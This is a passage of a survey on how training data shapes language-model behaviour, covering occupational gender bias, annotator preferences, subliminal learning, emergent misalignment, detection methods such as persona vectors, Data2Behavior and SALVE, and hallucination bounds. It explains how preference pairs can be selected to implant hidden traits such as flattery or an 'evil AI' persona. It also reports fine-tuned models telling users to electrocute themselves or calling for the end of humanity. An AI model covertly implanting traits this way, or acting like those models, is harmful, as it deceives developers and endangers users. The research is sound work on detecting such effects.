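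Counts from the fine-tuning data did not explain a similar shift in a newer model. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for short life stories of workers in 15 occupations, and used a second model to classify each character's gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If half of the base model's characters were women, the share of women after these stages would be 70%, 73% and 76%.

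The fine-tuning data contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and its mentions of these 15 occupations were mostly male. Neither count predicts the increase. A count limited to invented characters might have predicted it better, since the data also contains many texts unlike life stories. Occupational stereotypes remained, with carpenters still the least likely to be women and secretaries the most likely.

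Some of the first increase may come from the change in prompts. The base model cannot follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a first-person description to complete, but asked the later versions for a story. Thaler and colleagues had to change their prompts in a similar way. The later stages of Olmo 3 shared a prompt, but the uncertainty ranges for their ratios overlap widely, so the increase from one of these stages to the next is less certain than the difference from the base model.

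The prompt also determined whether some biases appeared. When it stated the character's gender, each stage of post-training made the stories about men more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women, the increase was only 0.27 after supervised fine-tuning and not significant after the later stages. When the model chose the gender, this difference between stories about men and women largely disappeared. A single bias score for a model therefore depends on the type of prompt used to measure it.

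*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that standard post-training methods, including reinforcement learning, improved answers overall but increased the differences in quality between demographic groups. It proposes training on matched prompts that differ only in demographic details. It separately evaluates questions where those details matter, such as a medical question that depends on sex, because identical treatment would be the wrong standard for them.

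### Annotators' choices

In preference data, the skew is in which answers people choose. Win rates can measure it, but features of an answer tend to occur together, so the win rate for one feature can include the effect of another. Suppose flattering answers win 60% of their comparisons and are the longer answer in 80% of them. They win 65% of the time when they are longer and 40% when they are shorter. Weighting the two cases equally gives a win rate of 52.5%, so flattery itself adds only 2.5 of the 10 points above 50%, and length accounts for the other 7.5.

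A logistic regression makes the same correction for many comparisons at once:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

where σ is the S-shaped curve from item response theory, *z* is how much more of the feature answer *A* has than answer *B*, and ℓ is the difference in length. The coefficient β estimates the effect of the feature for answers of equal length, and α allows for a general preference for whichever answer comes first.

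Researchers normally have to think of a feature before they can test it, but *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that looks for features automatically. The method converts both answers in a pair to embeddings and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct its input from a few active features, then represents each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model reads the pairs in which a feature is strongest and writes a description, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description on new pairs, and features that pass go into the regression.

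They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with a single right answer. The table gives the change in an answer's win rate when it has the feature, at equal length:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public votes on chatbot answers) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
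| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment (value-related questions) | Optimistic, leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The datasets contain conflicting preferences. LMArena users voted against refusals, often choosing toxic content instead, while HH-RLHF's annotators preferred refusals when requests were unethical. Jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely on HH-RLHF. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) likewise found that votes from a public arena did not favour polite answers, whereas the annotations in two other datasets did. Developers often mix such datasets, and the combined labels may train a model towards conflicting behaviours.

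The features are a starting point for inspection, since correlation alone does not show why people chose an answer. Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the sustainability result and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. The result could be mistaken for hostility to environmental concerns, but three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A model trained on these choices could still learn to avoid the subject where it is relevant. The features also leave some choices unexplained. They predicted the preferred answer with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained directly on the text.

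Some of the skew comes from how developers collect the choices. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, where a narrow selection of respondents distorts the result, and notes that asking people to pick one of two answers tends to favour assertive answers. Inconsistent annotators can also shift the result. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistency had been random, removing these people should have changed far fewer verdicts, except where the vote was close. The filtered majority is not necessarily the better reference, though, because consistent annotators can still judge poorly.

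### Changing the data and retraining

To find out whether the counted words cause the bias, Nadkarni and colleagues applied their method of editing and retraining to OLMo 2. They tested the model on sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design," where it has to identify which person the pronoun refers to. The bias is the difference in accuracy between pronouns that fit a job's stereotype and pronouns that don't. The researchers selected jobs for which the model showed a bias and, for three retraining runs, changed the stereotypical pronouns in all of the batch's documents that mentioned those jobs.

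The bias fell in both model sizes, for stereotypically male and female jobs alike. The comparison models had trained on the original documents in the same order, so the pronouns must have caused at least part of the bias. Biderman and colleagues had reported a similar effect in 2023 for an older model family. The experiment covered only 150 training steps for the larger model and 500 for the smaller one, both early on, so later data might have restored the bias. It also changed pronouns anywhere in a document, even when they didn't refer to the person with the job. Nadkarni and colleagues stress that co-occurrence is only part of the explanation. In a parallel test on facts, removing the documents that named both halves of a fact made the model less likely to learn it, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above a simple baseline.

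For coverage, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, used the intended test as the reference. They measured how well a corpus's word frequencies *P* match a benchmark's frequencies *Q* with the cross-entropy

$$H(Q, P) = -\sum_{w} Q(w) \log_2 P(w)$$

A word that makes up one in 1,000 words of the corpus contributes about 10 bits, weighted by its frequency in the benchmark, and a word that makes up one in 4,000 contributes about 12. A lower total means a closer match. The researchers ranked the documents of one web corpus by how much they improved the match with seven benchmarks, kept between 20% and 100% of the documents, and trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from each selection. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose by about 14 points for each bit the total fell, but accuracy on four other tests showed no trend. Choosing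 documents by their words also changes their topics and style, so the experiment shows that coverage matters but not that word frequency is the cause. The frequency of individual facts also matters, particularly for hallucination.

Movva and colleagues similarly reversed the preference labels on up to 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which voters had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, then retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), and its other scores hardly changed. Random relabelling could have weakened the original preference but would be unlikely to raise accuracy that far above chance, so these comparisons were probably a major cause of the low safety score. The original labels recorded what the voters chose, so they were not mistakes in the usual sense. Reversing them replaced the voters' preferences with the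 developers' standard for safe behaviour.

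## Unwanted traits from data that looks harmless

Some datasets change a model in ways that counting words or groups would not predict. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs never mention it. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow flaw makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. For example, a reader can spot insecure code in a dataset but could not tell from the code that a model trained on it would later recommend violence as a way to make quick money.

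### Number lists and a liking for owls

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues used a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to tell a language model to love owls. They had this model, the teacher, continue lists of random-looking numbers, then fine-tuned a student on those lists. The student was a copy of the same model without the owl prompt. After fine-tuning, it named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before.

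Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals and smaller open models. They kept only outputs made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators, fine-tuned each student on 10,000 of these, and sampled 5,000 answers to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" Qwen2.5-7B could acquire a liking for cats, eagles, owls or wolves but not for dolphins, and Llama 3.1 acquired none.

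The effect also depended on how the researchers trained the student. They used LoRA, which adds matrices whose rank limits how many independent directions of change they can represent. The cat trait transferred best at rank 8 and the eagle trait at rank 64. Much lower or higher ranks weakened the effect, and full fine-tuning removed it.

The system prompt mattered even more. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a model that favored wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. At rank 32, 50.4% of the student's answers mentioned wolves under the same prompt, but only 12.9% did under an empty prompt, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. When the training prompt instead identified the model as ChatGPT, the share was 97.9% under that prompt and 0.9% under the Qwen prompt. An auditor who tested this student only under the Qwen prompt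 would miss the effect of the data.

Nief and colleagues show that subliminal learning is fragile, but calling it an artifact of LoRA, as they do, is too narrow. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) trained only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and found stronger transfer than with ordinary LoRA training. Even Llama 3 models, which had barely responded before, acquired the teacher's preferences. The effect seems to depend more on which parameters are trained than on whether training uses LoRA. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public.

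### A shared steering vector

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (June 2026). A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text, to change its behaviour in a particular way. They argue that the owl prompt acts on the teacher much as a steering vector would, and that a student trained on the numbers the teacher generates learns a similar vector.

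They measured both vectors as average differences in activations:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Here *h* is the activation on a number prompt *x*, "ref" is the model before fine-tuning, and *s* is the system prompt. The first vector is the change in activation when the original model is given the trait prompt, and the second is the change from fine-tuning without any trait prompt. Their cosine similarity rose during training, but it stayed around 0.1 for a student trained on an unprompted teacher's numbers.

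Interventions gave stronger evidence than the similarity. Adding $v_{\text{student}}$ to the untrained model produced the trait without any fine-tuning. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the trait. When the researchers removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait.

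This account explains why some traits transfer and others don't. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between how well the teacher's vector could steer the untrained model and how strongly a student acquired the preference. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector failed to steer the model and the student failed to acquire the preference. The peacock vector steered the model well, but the student hadn't acquired the preference after two passes through the data and did so only after ten.

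It also explains why teacher and student usually have to be related. An "owl" vector has a meaning that many models share, but it also has side effects specific to one model, such as making certain numbers slightly more probable. The filter removes the words about owls but leaves these side effects. A student with the same starting parameters as the teacher can lower its loss on the numbers by moving along the owl vector, but an unrelated model can't. Blank and colleagues found, for instance, that the vectors from an Olmo 3 model made numbers written by Qwen harder to predict.

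The researchers acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete. One vector does not account for the whole effect in Qwen. The student also failed to acquire the trait when they trained it with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's update separately, even though both reached a similarly low loss. They traced this failure to a few parameters with very large gradients but do not have a full theory of why it happens.

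### Weak correlations that add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general account that covers ordinary text as well as number lists. It rests on an approximation. For a system prompt *s*, a user's prompt *p* and a response *r*,

$$\log P(r \mid p, s) \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p, r) \rangle$$

where φ turns a system prompt into a vector and ψ turns an example into a vector, each with roughly 10,000 dimensions. The effect of the owl prompt on any example is then

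$$\log P(r \mid p, s) - \log P(r \mid p) \approx \langle \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing), \psi(p, r) \rangle$$

where ∅ is the empty system prompt. If the result is positive, the example is correlated with loving owls, whatever it is about.

In lecture notes with the same title, Shetty, Syla and Li (2026) assume that fine-tuning leaves the vectors of the examples nearly unchanged and mainly moves φ(∅), the model's default state, towards the sum of those vectors. They derive that if many examples lean slightly towards owls, the sum leans strongly, and the model starts to act as if it had the owl prompt. Suppose each number list is only 1% more probable with the owl prompt than without it. A reader couldn't detect this from a single list, but over 10,000 lists the differences in log probability add up to about 100, which makes the whole dataset around 10⁴³ times more probable with the prompt.

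The same reasoning suggests that someone could assemble such a dataset from existing examples. Aden-Ali and colleagues' method, logit-linear selection, scores each preference pair by how much a system prompt increases a model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one:

$$w = \big[\log P(y^+ \mid x, s) - \log P(y^- \mid x, s)\big] - \big[\log P(y^+ \mid x) - \log P(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

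If the system prompt raises the log probability of the preferred answer by 0.5 and that of the rejected answer by 0.2, the pair scores 0.3. The method keeps the highest-scoring pairs. In one demonstration, the system prompt was an instruction to answer in Spanish. The preference data contained no Spanish, but a student model trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish.

These effects can pass between unrelated models. Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo 2 model to pick 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs, prompting it once for flattery and once to be an evil AI. Llama, Qwen and other models showed more of the intended trait after training on the selected pairs than after training on randomly chosen ones. Hu and colleagues also report that Draganov and colleagues transferred traits between different models by having the teacher answer a broad range of questions. Number lists may be the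 exception because they contain little except one model's side effects, while answers in ordinary language also contain patterns that different models represent in similar ways.

Logit-linear selection needs someone to choose the trait and keep the 3% of pairs that fit it best, so it does not show that unselected preference data has hidden effects. A biased judge could make a similar selection without anyone planning it. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral Qwen model wrote five continuations for each number prompt, and a second copy, prompted to love cats, judged them. It labelled the continuation whose probability the cat prompt raised most as preferred, and the one whose probability it raised least as rejected. Training on these labels increased the student's preference for cats, and swapping the labels reduced it. The results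 were also clear for lions but weak for pandas.

Magistrali and colleagues describe this as a channel of one bit per comparison, but each comparison could carry up to about 4.3 bits, because the judge picked the best and worst of five continuations, which allows 20 outcomes. The judge also worked from exact probabilities. A developer who asks a model in words which answer is better would get a noisier signal, and the paper explores that case only briefly.

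### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment after fine-tuning GPT-4o on answers containing insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves or called for the end of humanity. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material. The second control suggests that the code alone was not the cause. The model may have learned to act like an assistant that harms users without telling them, a role the teaching examples do not imply.

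Later studies produced the effect with bad medical or financial advice and found that models differ greatly in how susceptible they are. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets each. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination, and excluded test questions from the same subject area as the training data. For each behaviour they reported

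$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where *r* is the share of bad answers. A rise from 50% to 75% gives 0.5, because it uses up half of the room for getting worse. The average over behaviours and datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The last figure may say little about that model's data or character, since LoRA could adjust the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been incompetent rather than malicious.

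Most studies measure emergent misalignment with Betley and colleagues' original eight open-ended questions, which can miss it. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a score of 0.00 on those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. The questions track the overall size of the change well but are much worse at showing which behaviours have changed, particularly deception. Each of the 104 combinations of model and dataset was trained only once, so the exact ranking of models is uncertain.

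*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models were more susceptible. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relation with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters. In most cases, the models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem and kept over 90% of the task performance. The outcome therefore depends on when training stops as well as on the data.

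Domingues and colleagues consider the cause of emergent misalignment unresolved. One group of studies attributes it to a "misaligned persona", a direction in the model's activations that fine-tuning strengthens. This resembles the steering-vector account of subliminal learning. The weak-correlation account is also consistent with this explanation, because a malicious assistant would be more likely than a helpful one to write each insecure answer. Other explanations focus on the intent implied by the data or on properties of the training process.

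### Forecasts from reading the data

The flaws behind emergent misalignment are often visible, so a careful reader might be able to predict the damage. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. For each combination, a forecaster estimated the chance that fine-tuning would significantly increase the failure beyond the drift that harmless data causes. The test cases used models and datasets that the forecaster had not been trained on.

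Leading language models did poorly when Chen and colleagues gave them only a description of the case and 100 training examples, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. Splitting up the task worked better. An AI auditor searched the dataset and reported its harmful patterns. A model then scored how coherently the data pushed towards the failure in question and how strongly it pushed towards any failure. A logistic regression combined these two scores with how often the failure had occurred in earlier training runs and how often the target model showed it before training. This system reached an AUC of 0.801. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.785 when given the same four numbers, so most of the improvement in ranking came from the numbers rather than the regression, although the regression gave better-calibrated probabilities.

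It is less clear that the forecasts help developers clean their data. Chen and colleagues used them to filter 1,000 examples from UltraChat, a real fine-tuning dataset. On multiple-choice tests, models trained on the filtered data usually chose fewer misaligned answers than models trained on the unfiltered data, but results were mixed when they were compared with models trained after the same number of examples had been deleted at random. In longer simulated conversations, the difference between models trained on filtered and unfiltered data was within the margin of error.

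### The projection difference

An auditor can find nothing suspicious in a list of numbers, so other methods examine how a model responds internally to the data. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced one such method, persona vectors, in 2025. Researchers have a model answer the same questions under two prompts, one that encourages a trait, such as flattery, and one that discourages it. The persona vector *v* is the difference between the model's average activations under the two prompts.

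To screen a dataset, they compare each training answer $y_i$ with the answer $\hat y_i$ that the untrained model would give to the same prompt $x_i$:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, \hat y_i)\big]\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here *a* is the average activation over the tokens of an answer, and its product with *v* measures how far the answer lies in the direction of the trait. If the training answers average 3.1 on the flattery vector and the model's own answers average 2.0, the projection difference is 1.1, and we would expect training to make the model more flattering. Subtracting the model's own average matters because some prompts call for warmth anyway. A dataset of replies to grieving people might score high on flattery even if the model already answers that way.

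The method requires the model to write its own answer to every training prompt, which takes a lot of compute for a large dataset. The vectors seem stable enough to use. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in Olmo 3's pre-training could still steer the finished model. But the method can only check for traits that someone has thought of, and a developer training a model on a file of numbers has no particular reason to check for a preference for owls.

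### Data2Behavior

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, set out to predict a model's behaviour after fine-tuning without doing the fine-tuning. They call the task Data2Behavior. Their method first runs each of the *n* training examples through the untrained model and records the hidden state, meaning the activation, at the last token in every layer *l*. It then averages these over the dataset:

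$$\bar h^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}$$

Next, the researchers ask the untrained model a test question, such as "What is your favorite animal?" While the model processes the question, they add a multiple of the average to its activations in every layer:

$$\tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\,\bar h^{(l)}$$

The scaling factor α sets the strength of the push. The method samples ten answers to each question, and the share that mentions pandas, for example, is the predicted preference for pandas after training. No parameters change. On Qwen3-14B, a prediction took about 450 seconds of GPU time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning.

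Wang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets that each promoted one thing without mentioning it. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named it:

| | Before training | Predicted | After training on the biased data | After training on normal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 | 13.4 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 9.4 |
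| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

*Wang and colleagues replaced small changes with the value from before training, which is why three figures in the last column match the first.*

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom are close. For Reagan, the method correctly predicted a rise, but of 12.6 points instead of the 89 that training produced. A developer who saw the predicted 22% might well have accepted a dataset that made the model name Reagan almost every time. The method also underestimated the effect for pandas on a larger Qwen model, predicting 23.2% when the result was 63.4%.

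The method predicted that the model's preference for New York would rise, but it fell sharply. It fell even further after training on normal data, so the hidden bias was probably not responsible. The prediction would be little use to a developer, who needs to know how the trained model will behave. It may still have been right about the effect of the bias itself, since the model named New York slightly more often after the biased data than after the normal data. Wang and colleagues call the result an anomaly and leave it to future work.

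They also compared their method with a keyword search and with GPT-4o's judgement of the examples' meaning. Both scored zero on every dataset, but the researchers had already used keywords, language models and human annotators to remove anything related to the target. The zeros therefore confirm that this filtering worked, but don't show how such screens would perform on unfiltered data.

The choice of α is a more serious weakness. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result as the prediction, but a developer would have to choose α before knowing the outcome. With four Reagan examples, the prediction was 15.6% at α = 1, 17.6% at α = 2 and zero at α = 3, where the model's output broke down. Negative values of α lowered the Reagan preference, which is some evidence that the average points towards Reagan.

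In one case, the safety results lack even that support. For a set of harmless instructions that included safety topics, adding the average at α = 2 raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 47.25%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 48%. Since adding and subtracting had similar effects, the likely cause is that any disturbance weakens the model's refusals, not that the data contains a risk. Actually training the model on this set raised the rate by only about one point.

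Finally, every example in the biased datasets came from a biased source, whereas real fine-tuning data would be a mixture. If 1% of the examples carry a hidden preference, they contribute 1% of the average, and a larger α would amplify the other 99% just as much. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mixed data would be harder.

### Recovering a prompt from the data

Hu and colleagues took a different approach in September 2026. Their method, SALVE, looks for a system prompt that would make the untrained model likely to produce the dataset. They prove that, with unlimited unfiltered data, the best such prompt is the one the teacher actually had, because no other prompt gives the teacher's outputs a lower expected loss:

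$$s^* = \arg\min_s\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log P(y \mid x, s)\big]$$

Searching through all possible texts is infeasible, so SALVE begins with a soft prompt, which is a set of 128 vectors that replace the words in a system prompt. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors until the model predicts the number lists as well as it can. The vectors don't correspond to words, so the researchers then ask the same model to repeat its system prompt. The model writes candidate prompts one sentence at a time. After each sentence, SALVE tests the candidates as real system prompts on 256 training examples and keeps the four with the lowest loss.

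Eighteen of 20 runs on number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls produced a prompt that named the right animal. One prompt began by describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats". An earlier method that also puts a soft prompt into words succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, so most of the success comes from that step and not from the sentence-by-sentence search. Seven other ways of optimising a prompt never named the animal. Several found gibberish strings that lowered the loss.

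Unlike the projection difference and Data2Behavior, SALVE does not require anyone to guess the trait first. It also worked on the preference pairs that Hu and colleagues had selected for flattery or malice. For nearly all of the five student models, at least one of three runs recovered a prompt from which a second language model could usually identify the trait. Randomly chosen pairs almost always gave generic prompts. But the recovered prompts can contain invented details, such as a warning about being judgmental about carbs in a prompt that described flattery.

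A recovered prompt describes the data but does not predict how training on that data will change a model. SALVE found the teacher's preferred animal even in number lists that had no effect on a Llama student trained in the usual way. For a developer who only wanted to know about that training run, this would be a false alarm. It would still be a useful warning for one who might later change the training method, because training the embedding matrix did bring out the preference. Hu and colleagues report that SALVE also works when they mix the number lists with unrelated data. However, all of their datasets were built to contain a hidden trait, and in most of them the trait came from a single prompt. An ordinary fine-tuning dataset may change a model's behavior in several ways at once, and one short prompt would probably capture only the strongest effect.

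## Hallucination and the facts in the training data

Training data can lead a model to hallucinate in four ways. The data may mention a fact too rarely for the model to retain it, omit the fact entirely, or state it incorrectly. Fine-tuning on new facts, even correct ones, can also make a model give wrong answers about facts it used to get right. Each cause needs a different fix. Repeating a document may help the model retain a rare fact, but it can't supply a missing one, and it reinforces a false one.

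A single wrong answer is rarely enough to identify its cause. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of co-author Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. The training data may have contained the date once, incorrectly or not at all, and the output could look the same in each case.

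### Calibration

The best-developed theory concerns facts that are absent from the data, and it starts from calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) extends this idea to the statements a model generates. The paper groups all statements to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the statements' average frequency in real text.

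A calibrated model can still generate many false statements. Suppose that 10% of all the birthday sentences people write are about ten people whose birthdays are missing from the training data. Each person has 365 possible birthdays, so there are 3,650 candidate statements, of which ten are true. The training data doesn't show which ones are true, so the model spreads the 10% evenly over all of them. The model is calibrated because it gives the group the right total probability. But 3,640 of the 3,650 statements are false, so 9.97% of its birthday sentences would be hallucinations.

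Miscalibration measures the distance from this ideal:

$$\text{Mis}(g,p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{B}\sum_{y \in B}\left|\frac{p(B)}{|B|} - g(y)\right|$$

Here *g*(*y*) is the model's probability for statement *y*, *p*(*B*) is the frequency of group *B* in real text, and |*B*| is the number of statements in *B*. The result is 0 for a calibrated model and can't exceed 1.

Pre-training pushes models towards calibration. If a model gave a large group of statements too little probability overall, scaling up all their probabilities would lower the loss, so training should correct the error. Kalai and colleagues point to GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

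### The Good–Turing estimate

In practice nobody knows what share of real birthday sentences concerns facts missing from a corpus. Statisticians call this share the missing mass. In 1953 I. J. Good published a way to estimate it, which goes back to Alan Turing:

$$\widehat{MF} = \frac{\text{number of facts that appear exactly once}}{\text{number of observations}}$$

The monofact rate is the share of sentences in the training data whose fact appears only once. It estimates the chance that the next sentence someone writes will contain a new fact. This works because a sentence removed from the data contains a fact new to the rest only if that fact appeared once.

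Suppose a corpus has 1,000 birthday sentences. The birthdays of 200 people appear once each, and those of another 100 people eight times each. The monofact rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, even though two-thirds of the people appear only once. We would expect about one in five further birthday sentences to be about someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus.

The theory predicts errors on birthdays that appear nowhere in the corpus. The 200 single mentions are used to measure how much is missing, and the model may reproduce all 200 correctly.

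### The Kalai–Vempala bound

Kalai and Vempala proved that, under certain assumptions, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any training method:

$$g(H) \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis}(g,p) - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the hallucination rate, the total probability the model gives to false statements. The number of observations is *n*, and *s* increases with the ratio of false statements to true ones. The hallucination rate is at least the monofact rate minus the model's miscalibration and two allowances for error. In the birthday example, the monofact rate is 20%, so before the error allowances, a model with 5% miscalibration should hallucinate in at least about 15% of its birthday sentences.

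That figure is an estimate and not a guarantee, because the two allowances are large here. At 99% confidence and with 1,000 observations, the last term alone is 0.196, which cancels nearly all of the 0.2. The third term is even larger, at 0.82 for a corpus of any size, because each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. The bound is meant for facts with far more false versions, such as who ate what, where and when.

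Kalai and colleagues improved the result for birthdays by treating each person's birthday as a separate question and allowing "I don't know" as an answer. The third term shrinks to 2/364, or about 0.005, but the allowance for sampling grows to (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of observations. With a monofact rate of 20%, the new bound still guarantees nothing at 1,000 observations. At a million observations, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% minus the model's miscalibration, and at 100 million the 8% rises to 18%. They also show that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to roughly the monofact rate, so missing facts alone do not force a higher one.

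The theory predicts different hallucination rates for different kinds of fact. Kalai and Vempala expect the title of a published article to appear several times online, on its authors' pages and in indexes, so models should rarely need to invent one. Sums follow rules and need not appear in the data. Yet models of the time were notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible reason, which means that the missing mass is only one of several causes of hallucination.

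### Judging whether a statement is valid

The 2025 paper reaches the bound by a more general route, which compares generating statements with judging them. Imagine a classifier that has to decide whether a statement is valid. Half of its test cases are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this job. It accepts a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

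$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{IIV}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - d$$

where err is the share of generated statements that are wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{IIV}}$ is the classifier's error rate on the question "is it valid?", and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *d*, measures miscalibration at this one threshold. It is the difference between the share of real text and the share of generated text that lie above the threshold.

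The factor of two comes from the two mistakes the classifier can make. If it accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test cases, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as much. If it rejects valid statements that make up 20% of real text, its accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, because valid statements are half of the test. A calibrated model must also give 20% of its own probability to statements below the threshold. The valid statements there are few and each gets at most 1/|*E*|, so almost all of the 20% goes to errors, again about twice the classifier's loss.

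The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors. Mistakes arise because the model has to spread probability over statements that the data doesn't let it distinguish. The argument also covers mistakes unrelated to missing facts. For example, a model that uses only the previous two words can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". It will be wrong at least half the time on this pair, however much training data it has.

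Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. If every unseen statement has the same chance *q* of being true, a model with innovation *I* has an expected hallucination rate of *I*(1 − *q*), whether or not it is calibrated. If *I* is 10% and *q* is 1 in 365, the rate is 9.97%, the same as before. A model that only repeats correct training sentences never hallucinates, but it is of little use. Das and Srivastava conclude that more training data cannot by itself eliminate hallucination while a model keeps generating unseen statements. Their conclusion depends on assuming that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which rules out learning by inference.

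### Experiments that vary the monofact rate

A lower bound doesn't show how often a model actually hallucinates. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025; published in PNAS in February 2026) tested the relationship between the monofact rate and hallucination. They began with bigram models, which choose each item from counts of what followed the previous item in the training data. Every training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They controlled the monofact rate by drawing 10,000 statements for each model from distributions that repeated some facts more than others.

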